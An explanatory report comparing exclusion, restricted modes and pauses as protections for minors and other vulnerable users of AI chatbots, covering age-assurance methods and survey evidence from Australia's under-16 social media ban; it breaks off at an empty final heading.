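# Restricted Modes, Exclusion and Temporary Pauses as Protections for Vulnerable Users of AI

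## The three measures, the people they cover and how to compare them

Some people face greater risks than others when they use AI services such as chatbots. A company that wants to protect them can exclude them, give them a version without the risky parts, or withdraw the risky feature until engineers have fixed it. Between October 2025 and August 2026, three AI companies each announced one of these measures for minors. Little data exists on what followed. The most complete data on how people respond comes from social media, especially in Australia, which has barred under-16s from holding accounts on the main platforms since 10 December 2025. This data applies only partly to AI services, because a social network is of little use to a teenager whose friends have left it, but a chatbot works just as well without them.

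### What each measure does

*Exclusion* bars a group of users indefinitely from a whole service or a whole product within it. In October 2025, Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November (Fortune, 2025).

A *restricted mode* is a version of a service with some content, functions or capabilities removed for a particular group. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a version of ChatGPT with stronger limits on subjects such as self-harm, violence and explicit sexual content. The company automatically places users in this version if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if its software estimates that they are under 18.

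A *temporary pause* withdraws a service or feature from a group until a stated condition is met or a set date arrives. *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (Mosseri and Wang, 2025), a Meta announcement updated in January 2026, describes a pause in which teenagers would lose access to the company's AI characters "until the updated experience is ready" but keep its general assistant.

The three measures can be hard to tell apart in practice. A pause and an exclusion both remove access, and they differ only in the promise that a pause will end. If the condition for ending it is never met, the pause has become an exclusion. The label also depends on what counts as the service. A teenager who loses access to Meta's AI characters still has Instagram, so one could call the result a restricted Instagram. It is more useful to apply the label to the product that carries the risk. By that standard,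 Character.AI excluded minors from open-ended chat, even though it planned to let them continue making videos and stories.

### The people concerned

Minors are the simplest group to define, because age is a fact recorded on a passport or birth certificate and everyone leaves the group on a known birthday. Identifying them is harder in practice, because most people open an account by typing in a date of birth, and a service that needs more evidence must estimate the user's age or ask for proof. All such methods are called *age assurance*.

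Adults at risk include people in a suicidal crisis, people with an eating disorder and people who have come to depend on a chatbot. No document records that an adult is at risk. The risk is private, the person may not have noticed it, and it can change within a week. A service can only infer it from what someone writes, and must then decide how long to rely on that inference. People who learn that they lose access when they talk about their distress also have a reason to stop talking about it, while a person's age stays the same when a service asks about it.

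These measures cover researchers in fields such as computer security and biology because of what they ask for. A *dual-use request* asks for help that could serve either legitimate work or serious harm. Someone who asks how an intruder could enter a particular network may be paid to defend it or may be planning the attack, and the wording of the question is often identical. Researchers therefore have to prove their good purpose with evidence from outside the conversation. For biology, OpenAI asks applicants for verifiable identity, an organisational affiliation and a research purpose that fits their institution's mission. Schemes like this, which give vetted users capabilities withheld from everyone else, are called *trusted access*.

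An adult gets the full version of ChatGPT unless something suggests that they are a minor, but a biologist gets the limited version until they prove who they are and where they work. This restriction inconveniences researchers to protect other people, the possible victims of an attack. Proof of identity and workplace doesn't establish intent, which OpenAI still has to guess. *Request Daybreak Access*, the application page for OpenAI's computer-security scheme, says the checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

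### Four outcomes and a sum

Whatever the group, a measure leaves each member in one of four states. The person still uses the full service, uses a restricted mode, has gone to another service, or uses nothing of the kind. Call the shares of the group in these states f, r, d and n, so that

f + r + d + n = 1.

Each state has an average harm per person, which includes any harm that the person does to others. The expected harm per member of the group is then

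H = f·h_f + r·h_r + d·h_d + n·h_n.

Zero on this scale represents someone who neither uses the service nor misses it. h_d can be higher than h_f if people end up somewhere with weaker safeguards, or well below it if they end up somewhere tamer. h_n should not be assumed to be zero, because some people who no longer use the service relied on it for help. For someone who talked to a chatbot through bad nights and now talks to nobody, h_n is above zero and could exceed h_f.

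Australia offers weak evidence of this. Three months into the ban, *Early days, early insights* (2026), a survey by the country's online safety regulator, eSafety, asked children aged 10 to 15 how it had affected them. Most (65.4%) thought it had made no difference. Among the others, a small proportion found it harder to communicate or felt less connected, while some reported better relationships or less pressure to be on social media. The survey did not compare children who had lost their accounts with children who had kept them, so it cannot be used to estimate h_n, but it does give a reason not to assume that h_n is zero for everyone.

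In an example with invented numbers, 100 people use a service with h_f = 1, so the total harm without any measure is 100. Under exclusion, 40 stay on the full service, 30 go elsewhere and 30 are left with nothing. Under a restricted mode, 70 use the restricted version, 20 stay on the full service and 10 go elsewhere. Fewer people stay on the full service in the second case because of a guess that people make less effort to escape a version that still does most of what they want.

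| Measure (invented numbers) | f | r | d | n | Total harm if h_r = 0.3, h_d = 1.5 | Total harm if h_r = 0.6, h_d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | 40 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 85 | 55 |
| Restricted mode | 20 | 70 | 10 | 0 | 56 | 67 |

h_n is zero in both columns. When the restricted mode works well (h_r = 0.3) and the alternatives are worse than the original (h_d = 1.5), exclusion gives 40 + 45 = 85 and the restricted mode gives 20 + 21 + 15 = 56. When the restricted mode is less effective (h_r = 0.6) and the alternatives are milder (h_d = 0.5), exclusion gives 40 + 15 = 55 and the restricted mode gives 20 + 42 + 5 = 67. The ranking reverses even though everyone stays in the same state.

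Setting the two totals against each other shows what the choice turns on. With these shares and h_f = 1, the restricted mode does less harm whenever

70·h_r < 20 + 20·h_d + 30·h_n.

If h_d is 1.5 and h_n is zero, the restricted mode does better than exclusion at any h_r below about 0.71. If h_d is 0.5, h_r has to be below about 0.43. Neither change in the table reverses the ranking on its own. With a leakier restricted mode and h_d still at 1.5, the restricted mode comes to 77 and exclusion to 85. With milder alternatives and h_r still at 0.3, the figures are 46 and 55. Exclusion does better in the right-hand column, but lost help can cancel that advantage. Raising h_n from zero to 0.4 lifts exclusion from 55 to 67, level with the restricted mode.

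Exclusion could also fail to reduce total harm at all. If the other services were twice as harmful as the original (h_d = 2), the total under exclusion would be 40 + 60 = 100, the same as doing nothing, even though 60 of the 100 people had left.

A pause requires the same calculation twice, once for the weeks when the feature is off and once for the version that replaces it. People who moved to another service during the pause may not come back.

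Two simplifications here are questionable. The first is assigning each person to one state. People use several services at once, so they have to be classified by where they spend most of their time. The second is using averages, which depend on who ends up in each state. Teenagers who work to stay on a service may be the ones most attached to it, which would make h_f higher for them than for the original group. With dual-use requests, this effect could outweigh all the others, because a handful of people may account for nearly all the danger, and a measure that stops 95 researchers in 100 achieves little if the attacker is among the other five.

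### Circumvention, displacement and the count of blocked accounts

*Circumvention* means that someone the measure was meant to stop keeps using the full service through their own action. Examples are entering a false birthday, borrowing an older sibling's identity card and using a VPN, which makes a connection appear to come from another country. *Displacement* means that a user moves to another service because the first one excluded or restricted them. Circumvention adds to f and displacement adds to d.

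Some people in f have not circumvented anything but are *missed members*, people in the protected group whom the service fails to recognise. In the Australian survey, eSafety asked the 357 children who still held an account on a platform covered by the ban why they had one. Half (50.2%) said that the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, and 18.2% said that its check had got their age wrong. Other reasons involved the children's own actions, with 37.1% saying that their account listed them as 16 or older and 7.4% that they had used a VPN. The children could give several reasons, so the figures do not divide them cleanly into missed members and circumventers. The listed ages are also ambiguous, because a child could have entered a false birthday years before the ban rather than to get around it.

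The right remedy depends on this distinction. Better checks can reach a child who has never been checked, but a determined child may just find another way around them. The distinction also limits what we can conclude from the 7.4%. eSafety suggests that workarounds were uncommon partly because children rarely needed them. If so, stricter checks would reduce the number of missed members but lead some of them to use workarounds.

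Displacement is harder to establish, because by definition the restriction must have caused the move. In the same survey, the share of children who used messaging platforms at least daily rose from 40.5% before the ban to 52.3% three months into it. Use of Pinterest, which the ban did not cover, rose from 16.6% to 21.8%. How often children used AI chatbots did not change significantly. The increases look like displacement, but girls used messaging more often while using social media just as often as before, so their extra messaging did not replace social media use. eSafety leaves open whether children changed platforms in response to the ban or as they ordinarily do. Download figures are even weaker evidence. eSafety noted in *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia* that downloads of other apps had quickly spiked without a matching rise in use.

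The 4.7 million in that title, the best-known number about the Australian ban, is a count of accounts and doesn't measure circumvention or displacement. eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), a later compliance update, explains that one person often has several accounts on several platforms, and that some of the accounts the companies closed were already idle. The companies had good reason to close idle accounts, since a child could otherwise have switched to one. But a child who loses three accounts and keeps a fourth adds three to the total and still has access to social media.

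Later additions to the count are even harder to interpret, because the total can rise when more children try to get back in. By March 2026 the platforms had stopped more than 300,000 further accounts, including new ones that under-age users had created or tried to create since the ban began. The same caution applies to the 1,536,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts that Meta reported barring in the first year. The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026) reports that figure alongside the regulator's finding that most teenagers were still using social media.

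Counting children gives a very different impression. Of all the children in eSafety's survey, 37% had an account on a covered platform both before the ban and three months into it. Another 13% had an account before the ban but none three months in. This group was made up of the 10% of all children who still used the platforms without an account of their own and the 3% who had used none of them in the previous four weeks. These figures are still not enough to calculate the formula, because the survey does not separate children who watch as guests, which is closer to a restricted mode than to the full service, from those who get the full service by logging in as someone else, such as an older brother. The 3% who stopped may have gone to another service or to none.

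### Costs that the sum leaves out

H covers only harm within the group. A measure also takes benefits away from the group's members and places burdens on people outside the group, and each of these effects needs to be counted separately.

Of the two, lost benefits are easier to confuse with h_n. A workable rule is to count injuries in h_n and lost benefits separately. A person whose crisis deepens without a chatbot to talk to counts toward h_n, while a student who loses a patient explainer of algebra counts as a lost benefit. For researchers, lost benefits can be the main drawback of restrictions. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims. When it introduced trusted access for cybersecurity, it also warned that its safeguards against cyberattacks can affect developers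 and security professionals in their ordinary work.

*Wrongly restricted users* are people outside the group whom a service mistakes for members and restricts. In January 2026, OpenAI began to roll out *age prediction*, which uses an account's behaviour and details to estimate whether its user is a minor, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that the teen version switches on automatically when the software predicts that an eligible account may belong to someone under 18. An adult whom the software has misjudged must then accept the limits or prove their age, which nobody had asked about before.

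Even a low rate of such mistakes can affect many people, because the people outside a group usually outnumber those within it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a service has 100 minors and 900 adults, and that it wrongly restricts one adult in twenty. It then restricts 45 adults, compared with the 70 minors held in the restricted mode in the table. The harm totals of 56 and 67 do not include any harm to these adults.

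## How a service decides who belongs to the group

A service must work out which of its users are minors before it can exclude them, restrict them or pause a feature for them. Every method misses some minors and wrongly restricts some adults. Services also check the identity of researchers and try to detect distress in what people write, but most of the measurements concern age.

### Stated birthdays and face scans

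The simplest method is to ask users for their date of birth and accept the answer, which requires them to give up little privacy. It works only if children tell the truth. In the Australian survey, more than a third of the children who still held accounts said the account listed them as 16 or older. Asking is still useful as a first filter, since a 15-year-old who enters their real birthday goes straight into ChatGPT's teen version.

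Facial age estimation takes a photo or short video of the user's face and returns an estimated age. It requires no documents, which helps younger users who have none. NIST, the US standards agency, runs a continuing test of the software that is open to any developer. In 2014 the most accurate algorithm was wrong by 4.3 years on average. Biometric Update's *Biometric age estimation graduates with high marks from NIST, ACCS* reported that by May 2024 the average error for people aged 13 to 16 ranged from 2.5 to 5.2 years across six algorithms. Biometric Update's *Yoti trumpets NIST age estimation results and testing plans* reported that in October 2024 an algorithm from the British company Yoti had an average error of 1.88 years for the same age group. ROC (2026), an American developer, has since announced that it ranks first for this group, so the lowest error is probably now smaller.

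Even 1.88 years is a large error when the limit is a particular birthday. Part of NIST's test imitates an online space for 13- to 16-year-olds. Yoti's algorithm correctly admitted 57% of that age group and wrongly admitted about 8% of children aged 8 to 12.

Services can allow for errors in age estimates by adding a safety margin. British shops that sell alcohol often ask anyone who looks under 25 to prove that they are at least 18. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, recommends a similar approach for the country's planned ban on social media for under-16s, according to Love Ballymena's *UK social media ban* (2026). Platforms would set the threshold for the face scan above 16 and ask anyone whose estimated age is below it for other proof.

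If the software's errors follow a bell curve with an average size of 1.88 years, then by a rough calculation, the margin that raises the bar from 16 to 19 would cut the proportion of children just turned 15 who pass from about 34% to under 5%. But the proportion of people just turned 17 who fail the scan would rise from about 34% to about 80%, although they are old enough to use the service. Some of them will struggle to prove their age in another way, since about 150,000 British 16- and 17-year-olds have neither a passport nor a driving licence. Around 90% of the age group have a bank account, which they could use instead.

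A margin also can't make up for poor software. In NIST's May 2024 results, with the age threshold set at 25, the best algorithm wrongly cleared 4.7% of under-age people in good-quality photos, and the worst wrongly cleared 35.3%.

Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies*, dispute that face scans are privacy-friendly, because a face is sensitive data that the company usually didn't have before, and users can't verify that the company deletes the image. They cite the report of Australia's 2025 technology trial as an example of the opposing view. They also point to research in which some models were less accurate for women and people of colour, who would then have to provide further proof more often.

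### Documents and cryptographic proofs

In photo-ID matching, the user photographs a passport or driving licence and then takes a selfie or video. The checker confirms that the faces match and reads the date of birth from the document. Lueks and colleagues rate the assurance as high because the method relies on official documents, but their rating is a judgement, not a measured error rate. The method excludes people without documents and usually reveals far more than the user's age, including their name and photograph.

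A bank or mobile network that has already identified a customer can confirm the customer's age, so the service never sees an identity document. But the bank may learn which service the customer wants to use, and it may pass on a full date of birth when the service only needs to know whether the customer is old enough.

Cryptographic proof of age avoids much of this by separating the age check from the visit to the website. The user proves their age once to a bank, a public body or a specialist company, which issues a digital credential. When a website later requires proof of age, the user's phone can prove mathematically that its owner is, for example, over 18, without having to reveal anything else. In a 2024 Australian study that Lueks and colleagues cite, people of all ages were more comfortable with such credentials than with any other method.

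The proof can be no more accurate than the check behind the credential, and people without documents may be unable to get a credential. The proof also concerns the phone's owner, so a child using a parent's unlocked phone could pass unless the phone checks who is holding it.

### How ChatGPT predicts age

Age prediction does not require a photo or a document. For ChatGPT, OpenAI says the software may use signals such as the general topics a person discusses, the times of day when they are active, their pattern of use over time and the age of the account. The software also uses the user's stated age, but its prediction can override it.

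OpenAI says it defaults to the teen version when it is unsure of someone's age or has incomplete information. But its help page also describes people who start with the adult version and move to the teen version later, when an updated prediction suggests that they may be under 18. Some minors therefore probably use the adult version until the software has enough evidence to move them.

When age prediction moves an account to the teen version, the account stays active, and the user receives an email and a prompt to verify their age. A minor can keep using the teen version. An adult can do the same or verify their age through Persona, an outside company that asks for a live selfie, a government ID or, in some countries, both. Persona deletes the images within seven days and sends OpenAI a date of birth or an age estimate. If Persona confirms that the user is an adult, OpenAI lifts the restrictions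 and stops running age prediction on the account. An account can also leave the teen version without this check if the software later classifies the user as an adult.

A service that stops predicting a user's age after an age check avoids mistaking verified adults for children again, but it could miss a child who later uses the account. For example, an older brother could verify his age and then give his account to his 14-year-old sister.

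Wrongly restricted adults are also less certain to regain full access than OpenAI first suggested. In January 2026 the company said such users would always have a fast, simple way to restore it with a selfie. On its help page, it now promises this only to adults whom an updated prediction has moved out of the adult version. Others have to check whether their account offers the option.

TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes early complaints from paying adult subscribers who were put in the teen version and resented having to give personal details to leave it. One Reddit user threatened to delete their account if OpenAI asked for a selfie. The article suggests that new accounts, late-night use and questions on subjects that interest teenagers may mislead the software. That is plausible given OpenAI's list of signals, but the complaints can't show how often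 the software misclassifies adults, because those it classifies correctly have no reason to complain.

OpenAI concedes that age prediction "is not perfect" but gives no error rate in its announcement or help page. Lueks and colleagues found no clear data on how well this kind of method works in general. Based on the Australian trial, they think behaviour is unlikely to easily distinguish a 15-year-old from a 16-year-old. The same difficulty applies to ChatGPT's cutoff at 18, because a student's questions may hardly change between 17 and 18.

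### Errors among ten million users

Suppose a chatbot has 10 million users, 10% of them minors, and its software correctly flags 88% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults. It would miss 120,000 of the 1 million minors and restrict 450,000 of the 9 million adults. Adults would make up 34% of the 1.33 million people it flags.

| Invented case | Minors missed | Adults wrongly restricted | Adults as a share of those flagged |
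|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of users are minors; software catches 88% of minors and flags 5% of adults | 120,000 | 450,000 | 34% |
| Same software, but 5% of users are minors | 60,000 | 475,000 | 52% |
| 10% of users are minors; stricter setting catches 95% of minors and flags 12% of adults | 50,000 | 1,080,000 | 53% |

When minors make up a smaller share of users, most of the people the same software flags are adults. The stricter setting restricts another 70,000 minors but also another 630,000 adults, or nine adults for each extra minor.

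Letting users verify their age reduces the number of wrongly restricted adults, but it can also let minors back in. If 100,000 of the flagged minors tried a selfie check that wrongly passed 5% of them, 5,000 would regain the full service, in addition to the 120,000 the software missed.

How much an adult loses by being wrongly placed in the group depends on which protection the service applies. Suppose the full service is worth 1 to each adult and the restricted mode keeps 0.8 of that value. A wrongly restricted adult then loses 0.2, and a wrongly excluded adult loses 1. Across 450,000 such adults, the total loss is 90,000 with restriction and 450,000 with exclusion. A pause causes the same loss as exclusion while it lasts.

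Age verification narrows the gap between exclusion and the restricted mode for adults who can use it. Suppose proving their age means a loss of 0.3 in effort and privacy. An excluded adult will do it, and lose 0.3 instead of 1. A restricted adult won't, because the restrictions are a loss of only 0.2. But an adult who can't prove their age loses the full 1 under exclusion, five times as much as under the restricted mode.

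The same difference affects how sure a service should be before it acts. Let p be the probability that a user is a minor, B the benefit of protecting a minor and C the cost to a wrongly flagged adult. Acting does more good than harm if

p·B > (1 − p)·C, or equivalently p > C / (B + C).

If B is 1, a service should apply the restricted mode (C = 0.2) to anyone with more than a one-in-six chance of being a minor, and exclusion (C = 1) to anyone with more than a one-in-two chance. OpenAI's default to the teen version in cases of doubt is therefore easier to defend than a default to exclusion. This assumes that both measures benefit minors equally. If exclusion protected them better, its threshold would be lower.

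Figures on how many adults are wrongly turned away are hard to find. For its *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026), Ofcom questioned 32 pornography, social media and dating services, which together had completed more than 69 million age checks in the second half of 2025. Only six could supply the number of appeals they had upheld, and many offered no appeal. On average, 57.8% of the people who completed the checks passed. It is unclear how many of the others were adults, because nobody knows how many children took the checks.

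### What Ofcom counts as "highly effective"

The UK's Online Safety Act requires some services to use "highly effective" age assurance, and Ofcom judges methods by four criteria:

- *Technical accuracy*: the method determines age correctly in tests.
- *Robustness*: it still works in real conditions, including when children try to fool it.
- *Reliability*: it gives consistent results based on trustworthy evidence.
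- *Fairness*: it avoids making more mistakes about some groups of people than others.

Ofcom lists seven methods that can meet these criteria for an age limit of 18: face scans, photo-ID matching, bank checks, digital identity services, credit card checks, mobile network checks and email-based estimation. A stated birthday does not qualify. For the planned social media ban, Ofcom's *Rapid assessment of highly effective age assurance at 16* (2026) narrowed the list to the first four. *UK social media ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that the other three can show only that someone is at least 18.

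The methods on the list can work, but not every company implements them well. Ofcom found services that had no safety margin for face scans or no liveness detection, which checks that the camera is seeing a live person and not a photograph. Ofcom also accepts that children can get around any method to some extent (Jackson, 2026, *Ofcom sets out "highly effective" UK age checks for Under 16s*).

Neither list includes age prediction, which Ofcom calls age inference. Ofcom's main objection, quoted in Biometric Update's *Social media companies have failed to enforce their minimum age requirements*, is that the method can only work after a child has joined a service and used it for some time. Ofcom also found that performance varied and that some social media companies' systems may have failed to identify large numbers of children. It wants companies to replace age inference or add a listed method,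 unless they can prove with reliable evidence that their system is highly effective.

The objection about timing is decisive for exclusion, which is meant to keep children out from the first day. It is weaker for a restricted mode, where a late prediction still protects the child from then on. Age prediction also has an advantage over a single check on entry. Lueks and colleagues consider it hard to circumvent, because a user can't easily change an account's whole history, and it can detect when a child takes over an adult's account. They note that experts see it as more useful for deciding who needs a stronger check. However, children could escape it by opening one short-lived account after another.

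Ofcom sees a use for past activity in confirming that users are adults. Stanciuc reports that platforms may be able to infer some adults' ages this way, although many others will have to prove theirs. Confirming that someone is an adult is easier than finding children, because an account opened 18 years ago almost certainly belongs to an adult, while no comparable fact identifies a child.

### Privacy and free speech

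The most common objection to age checks is that a rule meant for children forces adults to identify themselves. Lueks and colleagues cite a British poll in which large majorities favoured age checks in principle but only 37% would show proof of age to use social media.

Critics also fear leaks. Jackson mentions a breach at the chat platform Discord that exposed British users' government identity documents. Defenders of age checks reply that companies can delete the data quickly or leave the check to a specialist, as OpenAI does with Persona. The law can also require deletion. *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (Liu and Scheffler, 2026) reports that, of the 25 US states that had age-verification laws for pornography in January 2026, 18 prohibited companies from keeping personal information after the check and five prohibited them from retaining it at any time. These safeguards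 depend on companies following the rules, and users can't see whether they do. Cryptographic proof is a stronger safeguard because the website never receives the document, although whoever issues the credential may still see it.

Age prediction avoids documents but gives companies a reason to study their users and store more data about them. Only about 16% of Australian adults in the 2024 study were comfortable with technology that tracks online activity to guess age, compared with about 38% for sharing a face scan or voice print and two-thirds for showing an official identity card. Agreeing to let a chatbot use a conversation to write an answer is different from agreeing to let it use the conversation to judge one's age, even if the company already holds the data and, as Lueks and colleagues note, platforms routinely profile their users for advertising. OpenAI lets some users opt out of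 prediction by verifying their age, but verification also reduces their privacy.

None of Ofcom's four criteria covers privacy, and British services have to meet data protection law separately. The European Commission's guidelines, however, require a platform to choose the least intrusive of several equally effective methods.

The free-speech objection to age checks is that adults may give up lawful material because they don't want anyone to have a record of their interest in it. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, a trade association for the adult industry used this argument against a Texas law that requires pornography sites to verify ages. The US Supreme Court upheld the law by six votes to three in June 2025. As Liu and Scheffler explain, the majority considered the burden on adults incidental to the goal of protecting children and therefore applied intermediate scrutiny. A law passes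 this test if the government's aim "would be achieved less effectively absent the regulation" and the law does not burden "substantially more speech than is necessary". The test is more lenient than strict scrutiny, which an earlier online decency law had failed in *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union*.

The ruling concerns sexual material and does not settle whether a state could require age checks for a general chatbot, which people also use for homework and medical questions. The First Amendment restrains governments, so it gives an adult no claim against a company that predicts ages on its own initiative. Courts elsewhere may weigh the interests differently. Biometric Update reports that France's Constitutional Council found that a law limiting social media use by under-15s infringed freedom disproportionately.

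The choice of method could matter in future American court cases. Sixteen of the 25 state laws expressly accept government identity documents, and Liu and Scheffler link the use of these documents to greater risks of surveillance, data breaches and self-censorship. If a cryptographic proof can keep children out equally well, it is harder to argue that a law requiring uploaded documents burdens no more speech than necessary.

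## Excluding under-16s from social media accounts in Australia

Australia's social media ban is the best-measured case of excluding minors from an online service. Three research teams questioned young people within about four months of the ban taking effect, and all three found that most of the children it covered were still using the platforms. Their findings differ on how much use fell, and researchers disagree about whether the ban will become more effective over time.

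### What the law requires

The Social Media Minimum Age Act requires platforms to take "reasonable steps" to prevent Australians under 16 from having accounts. eSafety considers that the Act covers ten platforms: Facebook, Instagram, Kick, Reddit, Snapchat, Threads, TikTok, Twitch, X and YouTube. It doesn't cover online games or messaging services such as WhatsApp, and parents can't exempt their own child.

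The law lets each platform choose its own age checks, though eSafety warned them that asking users for their date of birth was not enough by itself. When the law took effect, a company that failed to take reasonable steps to exclude under-16s risked a fine of up to A$49.5 million. Children and parents face no penalty.

The law also concerns accounts, not viewing. A 13-year-old may still watch YouTube without logging in.

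### How far accounts and use fell

eSafety questioned the same 803 children, aged 10 to 15, shortly before the ban and again in March and April 2026. The share with an account on at least one covered platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%. The share who had used a covered platform in the previous four weeks, with or without an account, fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%. At both times about three in five children used social media daily.

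The gap between accounts and use is clearest on YouTube. The share of children with a YouTube account fell from 33.2% to 23.3%, the largest drop on any platform. But the share who used YouTube went from 78.0% to 73.6%, a change that was not statistically significant. One child told eSafety that they could now only watch as a guest, "which is limited".

Reports of the ban sometimes say that four in ten children have accounts and sometimes that seven in ten kept theirs. Both figures are correct, but the first is a share of all children and the second is a share of those who had an account before the ban. Dividing the 37% of children who had an account both before and after the ban by the 52.4% who had one before gives about 71%.

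For *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (*BMJ*, 2026), Barnes, Hall and colleagues recruited 436 adolescents before the ban and questioned 408 of them again about three months after it began. The share who had used a covered platform in the previous week fell from 95% to 86% among those aged 12 and 13, and from 98% to 89% among those aged 14 and 15. Even these small falls may be overstated, because the percentages seem to be out of everyone recruited, which would count teenagers who had left the study as non-users. Dividing instead by the number who answered the follow-up question on daily use gives about 92% for the younger group and 98% for the older group, so the older group's use would hardly have changed.

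Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues (2026), in *Why Bans Fail*, had no measurement from before the ban. They surveyed 507 Australians aged 14 to 18 in March and April 2026 and compared those under 16 with those over it. Of the 14- and 15-year-olds, 63.8% had used a covered platform in the past week, against 87.1% of those aged 16 to 18. If the younger group would otherwise have matched the older one, then

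compliance = 1 − 63.8/87.1 ≈ 27%.

"Compliance" here means not using the platforms at all, which is an odd use of the word because the law places no obligations on teenagers. A 14-year-old who watched YouTube as a guest, which the law allows, would apparently count as non-compliant.

The 27% estimate also depends heavily on the comparison group. Use rises with age, from 81% at 16 to 91% at 18, so the older teenagers' average may overstate how many 14- and 15-year-olds would have used the platforms without a ban. Comparing only with 16-year-olds lowers the estimate to about 21%. Bursztyn and colleagues also tried a comparison with American 14- and 15-year-olds, 97.5% of whom had used the platforms, and this raises the estimate to 35%.

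The commercial pollster Pureprofile (2026) found in June that 78% of under-16s still used the banned platforms, down from 84% in 2025. The table compares the estimates.

| Survey | Ages | Use after the ban | Compared with | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eSafety | 10–15 | 81.5% in four weeks | 85.9%, same children before | 5% |
| Barnes and colleagues | 12–13 | 86% in a week | 95%, same group before | 10% |
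| Barnes and colleagues | 14–15 | 89% in a week | 98%, same group before | 8% |
| Bursztyn and colleagues | 14–15 | 63.8% in a week | 87.1%, ages 16–18 | 27% |
| Pureprofile | Under 16 | 78% | 84% in 2025 | 7% |

Age does not easily explain the low figure of 63.8%, since older children use social media more and this sample was older than eSafety's. The shorter period accounts for some of the difference from eSafety's survey, but not for the difference from Barnes and colleagues' survey, which also asked about a single week. Recruitment probably matters more. Barnes and colleagues found participants partly through advertisements on social media, which may have attracted families who were especially concerned about the subject, while Bursztyn and colleagues used a standing panel of school students.

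Sampling chance may also have played a part. Only 45% of the 507 teenagers were 14 or 15. When Bursztyn and colleagues reported on roughly 2,000 respondents in a later policy brief, the share using a banned platform had risen to about three-quarters. They still estimated compliance at around 25%, which implies that nearly all the older teenagers in the larger sample used one.

Shame or fear of getting into trouble doesn't seem to have made respondents underreport. Bursztyn and colleagues checked this with a randomised-response question, in which chance partly determines each person's answer. Nobody can tell what an individual did, but researchers can still calculate the share for the group. That share was 64.5%, almost the same as when respondents were asked directly, although people often misunderstand questions of this kind.

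For the first few months, the falls of 5% to 10% are more believable than the 27% fall, because eSafety and Barnes and colleagues questioned the same children before and after. These figures could still slightly understate the effect, since the children were a few months older the second time and would ordinarily have used social media a little more.

### Testing for a jump at the sixteenth birthday

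A fall in use after the ban could have other causes, such as the end of the summer holidays. Barnes and colleagues tried to isolate the ban's effect with a *regression discontinuity* design, which compares teenagers just under 16 with those just over. The two groups are very similar, except that the ban covers only the younger one. If use rises sharply at 16, the ban is the most likely reason.

The researchers measured the teenagers' ages in days. They fitted one straight line to the results for those just under 16 and another to the results for those just over, giving more weight to those nearest their 16th birthday. The gap between the two lines at exactly 16 is the estimated effect of the ban on people of about that age.

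They found no clear gap. The estimated difference in the probability of daily use was about 5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 92 points in one direction to 83 in the other. The difference in time spent was 0.35 on a seven-point scale, and its interval also included zero. Newspapers can fairly report that no effect was detected, but this is not evidence that the ban had no effect, because the interval for daily use is wide enough to be compatible with almost any result.

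The sample was too small for the method. Only people close to 16 enter the calculation, which left 87 teenagers in the analysis of daily use and 135 in the analysis of time spent. Even with the planned 450 recruits, simulations suggested that the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap only if it was as large as 45 percentage points. The study could easily have missed a ten-point drop in daily use caused by the ban.

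The cutoff also has problems. Sixteen is the age of consent in most Australian states and the age at which teenagers can get a learner's driving licence, and either might change how they use social media. The researchers also found a jump in socioeconomic status at the cutoff, so the two groups were less alike than the method requires. They sorted participants by age at the follow-up, so they counted someone who turned 16 in February as outside the ban, although it had applied to that person for about two months.

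The simple before-and-after figures are more suggestive of an effect. Daily use of social media fell from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds, while it rose from 80% to 89% among those 16 and over. If the younger group would otherwise have followed the same trend as the older one, the ban reduced their daily use by well over nine points. But only 97 of the older teenagers answered, and daily use hardly changed among 12- and 13-year-olds (51% to 49%). The 14- and 15-year-olds spent roughly 15 minutes less a day on social media.

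### Platforms that did not check and children who got around them

Most children who kept their accounts did not need to trick the platforms. The most common reason in eSafety's survey was that the platform had never asked for their age. Respondents gave this reason most often for YouTube (48.7%) and least often for Facebook (28.2%). One parent reported that her daughter's accounts had stayed open even though the girl had signed up with her real date of birth.

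The other surveys had similar results. Bursztyn and colleagues found that 64% of 14- and 15-year-olds had not had an account removed. Pureprofile found that only one in three under-16s had gone through a face scan, and half of those had passed as over 16. In the study by Barnes and colleagues, the most common check among users aged 14 and 15 was a question about their age (39%), followed by a selfie or picture (27%).

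Circumvention was less common. Leaving aside accounts that listed an age of 16 or above, 12.0% of the account holders in eSafety's survey had used a trick such as make-up or someone else's identity document. Parents had helped 10.9% get around the rules, and 8.5% had opened a new account after losing one. Barnes and colleagues found that 12- and 13-year-olds who still used the platforms often borrowed another person's account (29%), while those aged 14 and 15 more often had a fake one of their own (19%). Only 2% to 3% used a VPN or similar service.

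Bursztyn and colleagues report far higher figures. Among teenagers affected by the restrictions, 57% had used or seen false answers to an age check, 44% false birthdays at sign-up, 42% a relative's account and 30% VPNs. Because these figures cover only affected teenagers and include methods they had merely seen, they don't show how many under-16s do these things. They do suggest that many teenagers could get around the checks if platforms checked everyone, since those who had met an obstacle knew several ways past it, and 75% of those covered by the ban called circumvention easy or very easy.

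Better age checks would remove many accounts, though some of the children would return. In eSafety's survey, 34.7% of children who had accounts before the ban said a platform had closed one because of it. Three months into the ban, only about a quarter of all those who had accounts before it had none left. Some children whose accounts were closed had a second one, and others opened a new one or won an appeal.

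### Other services and parents' knowledge

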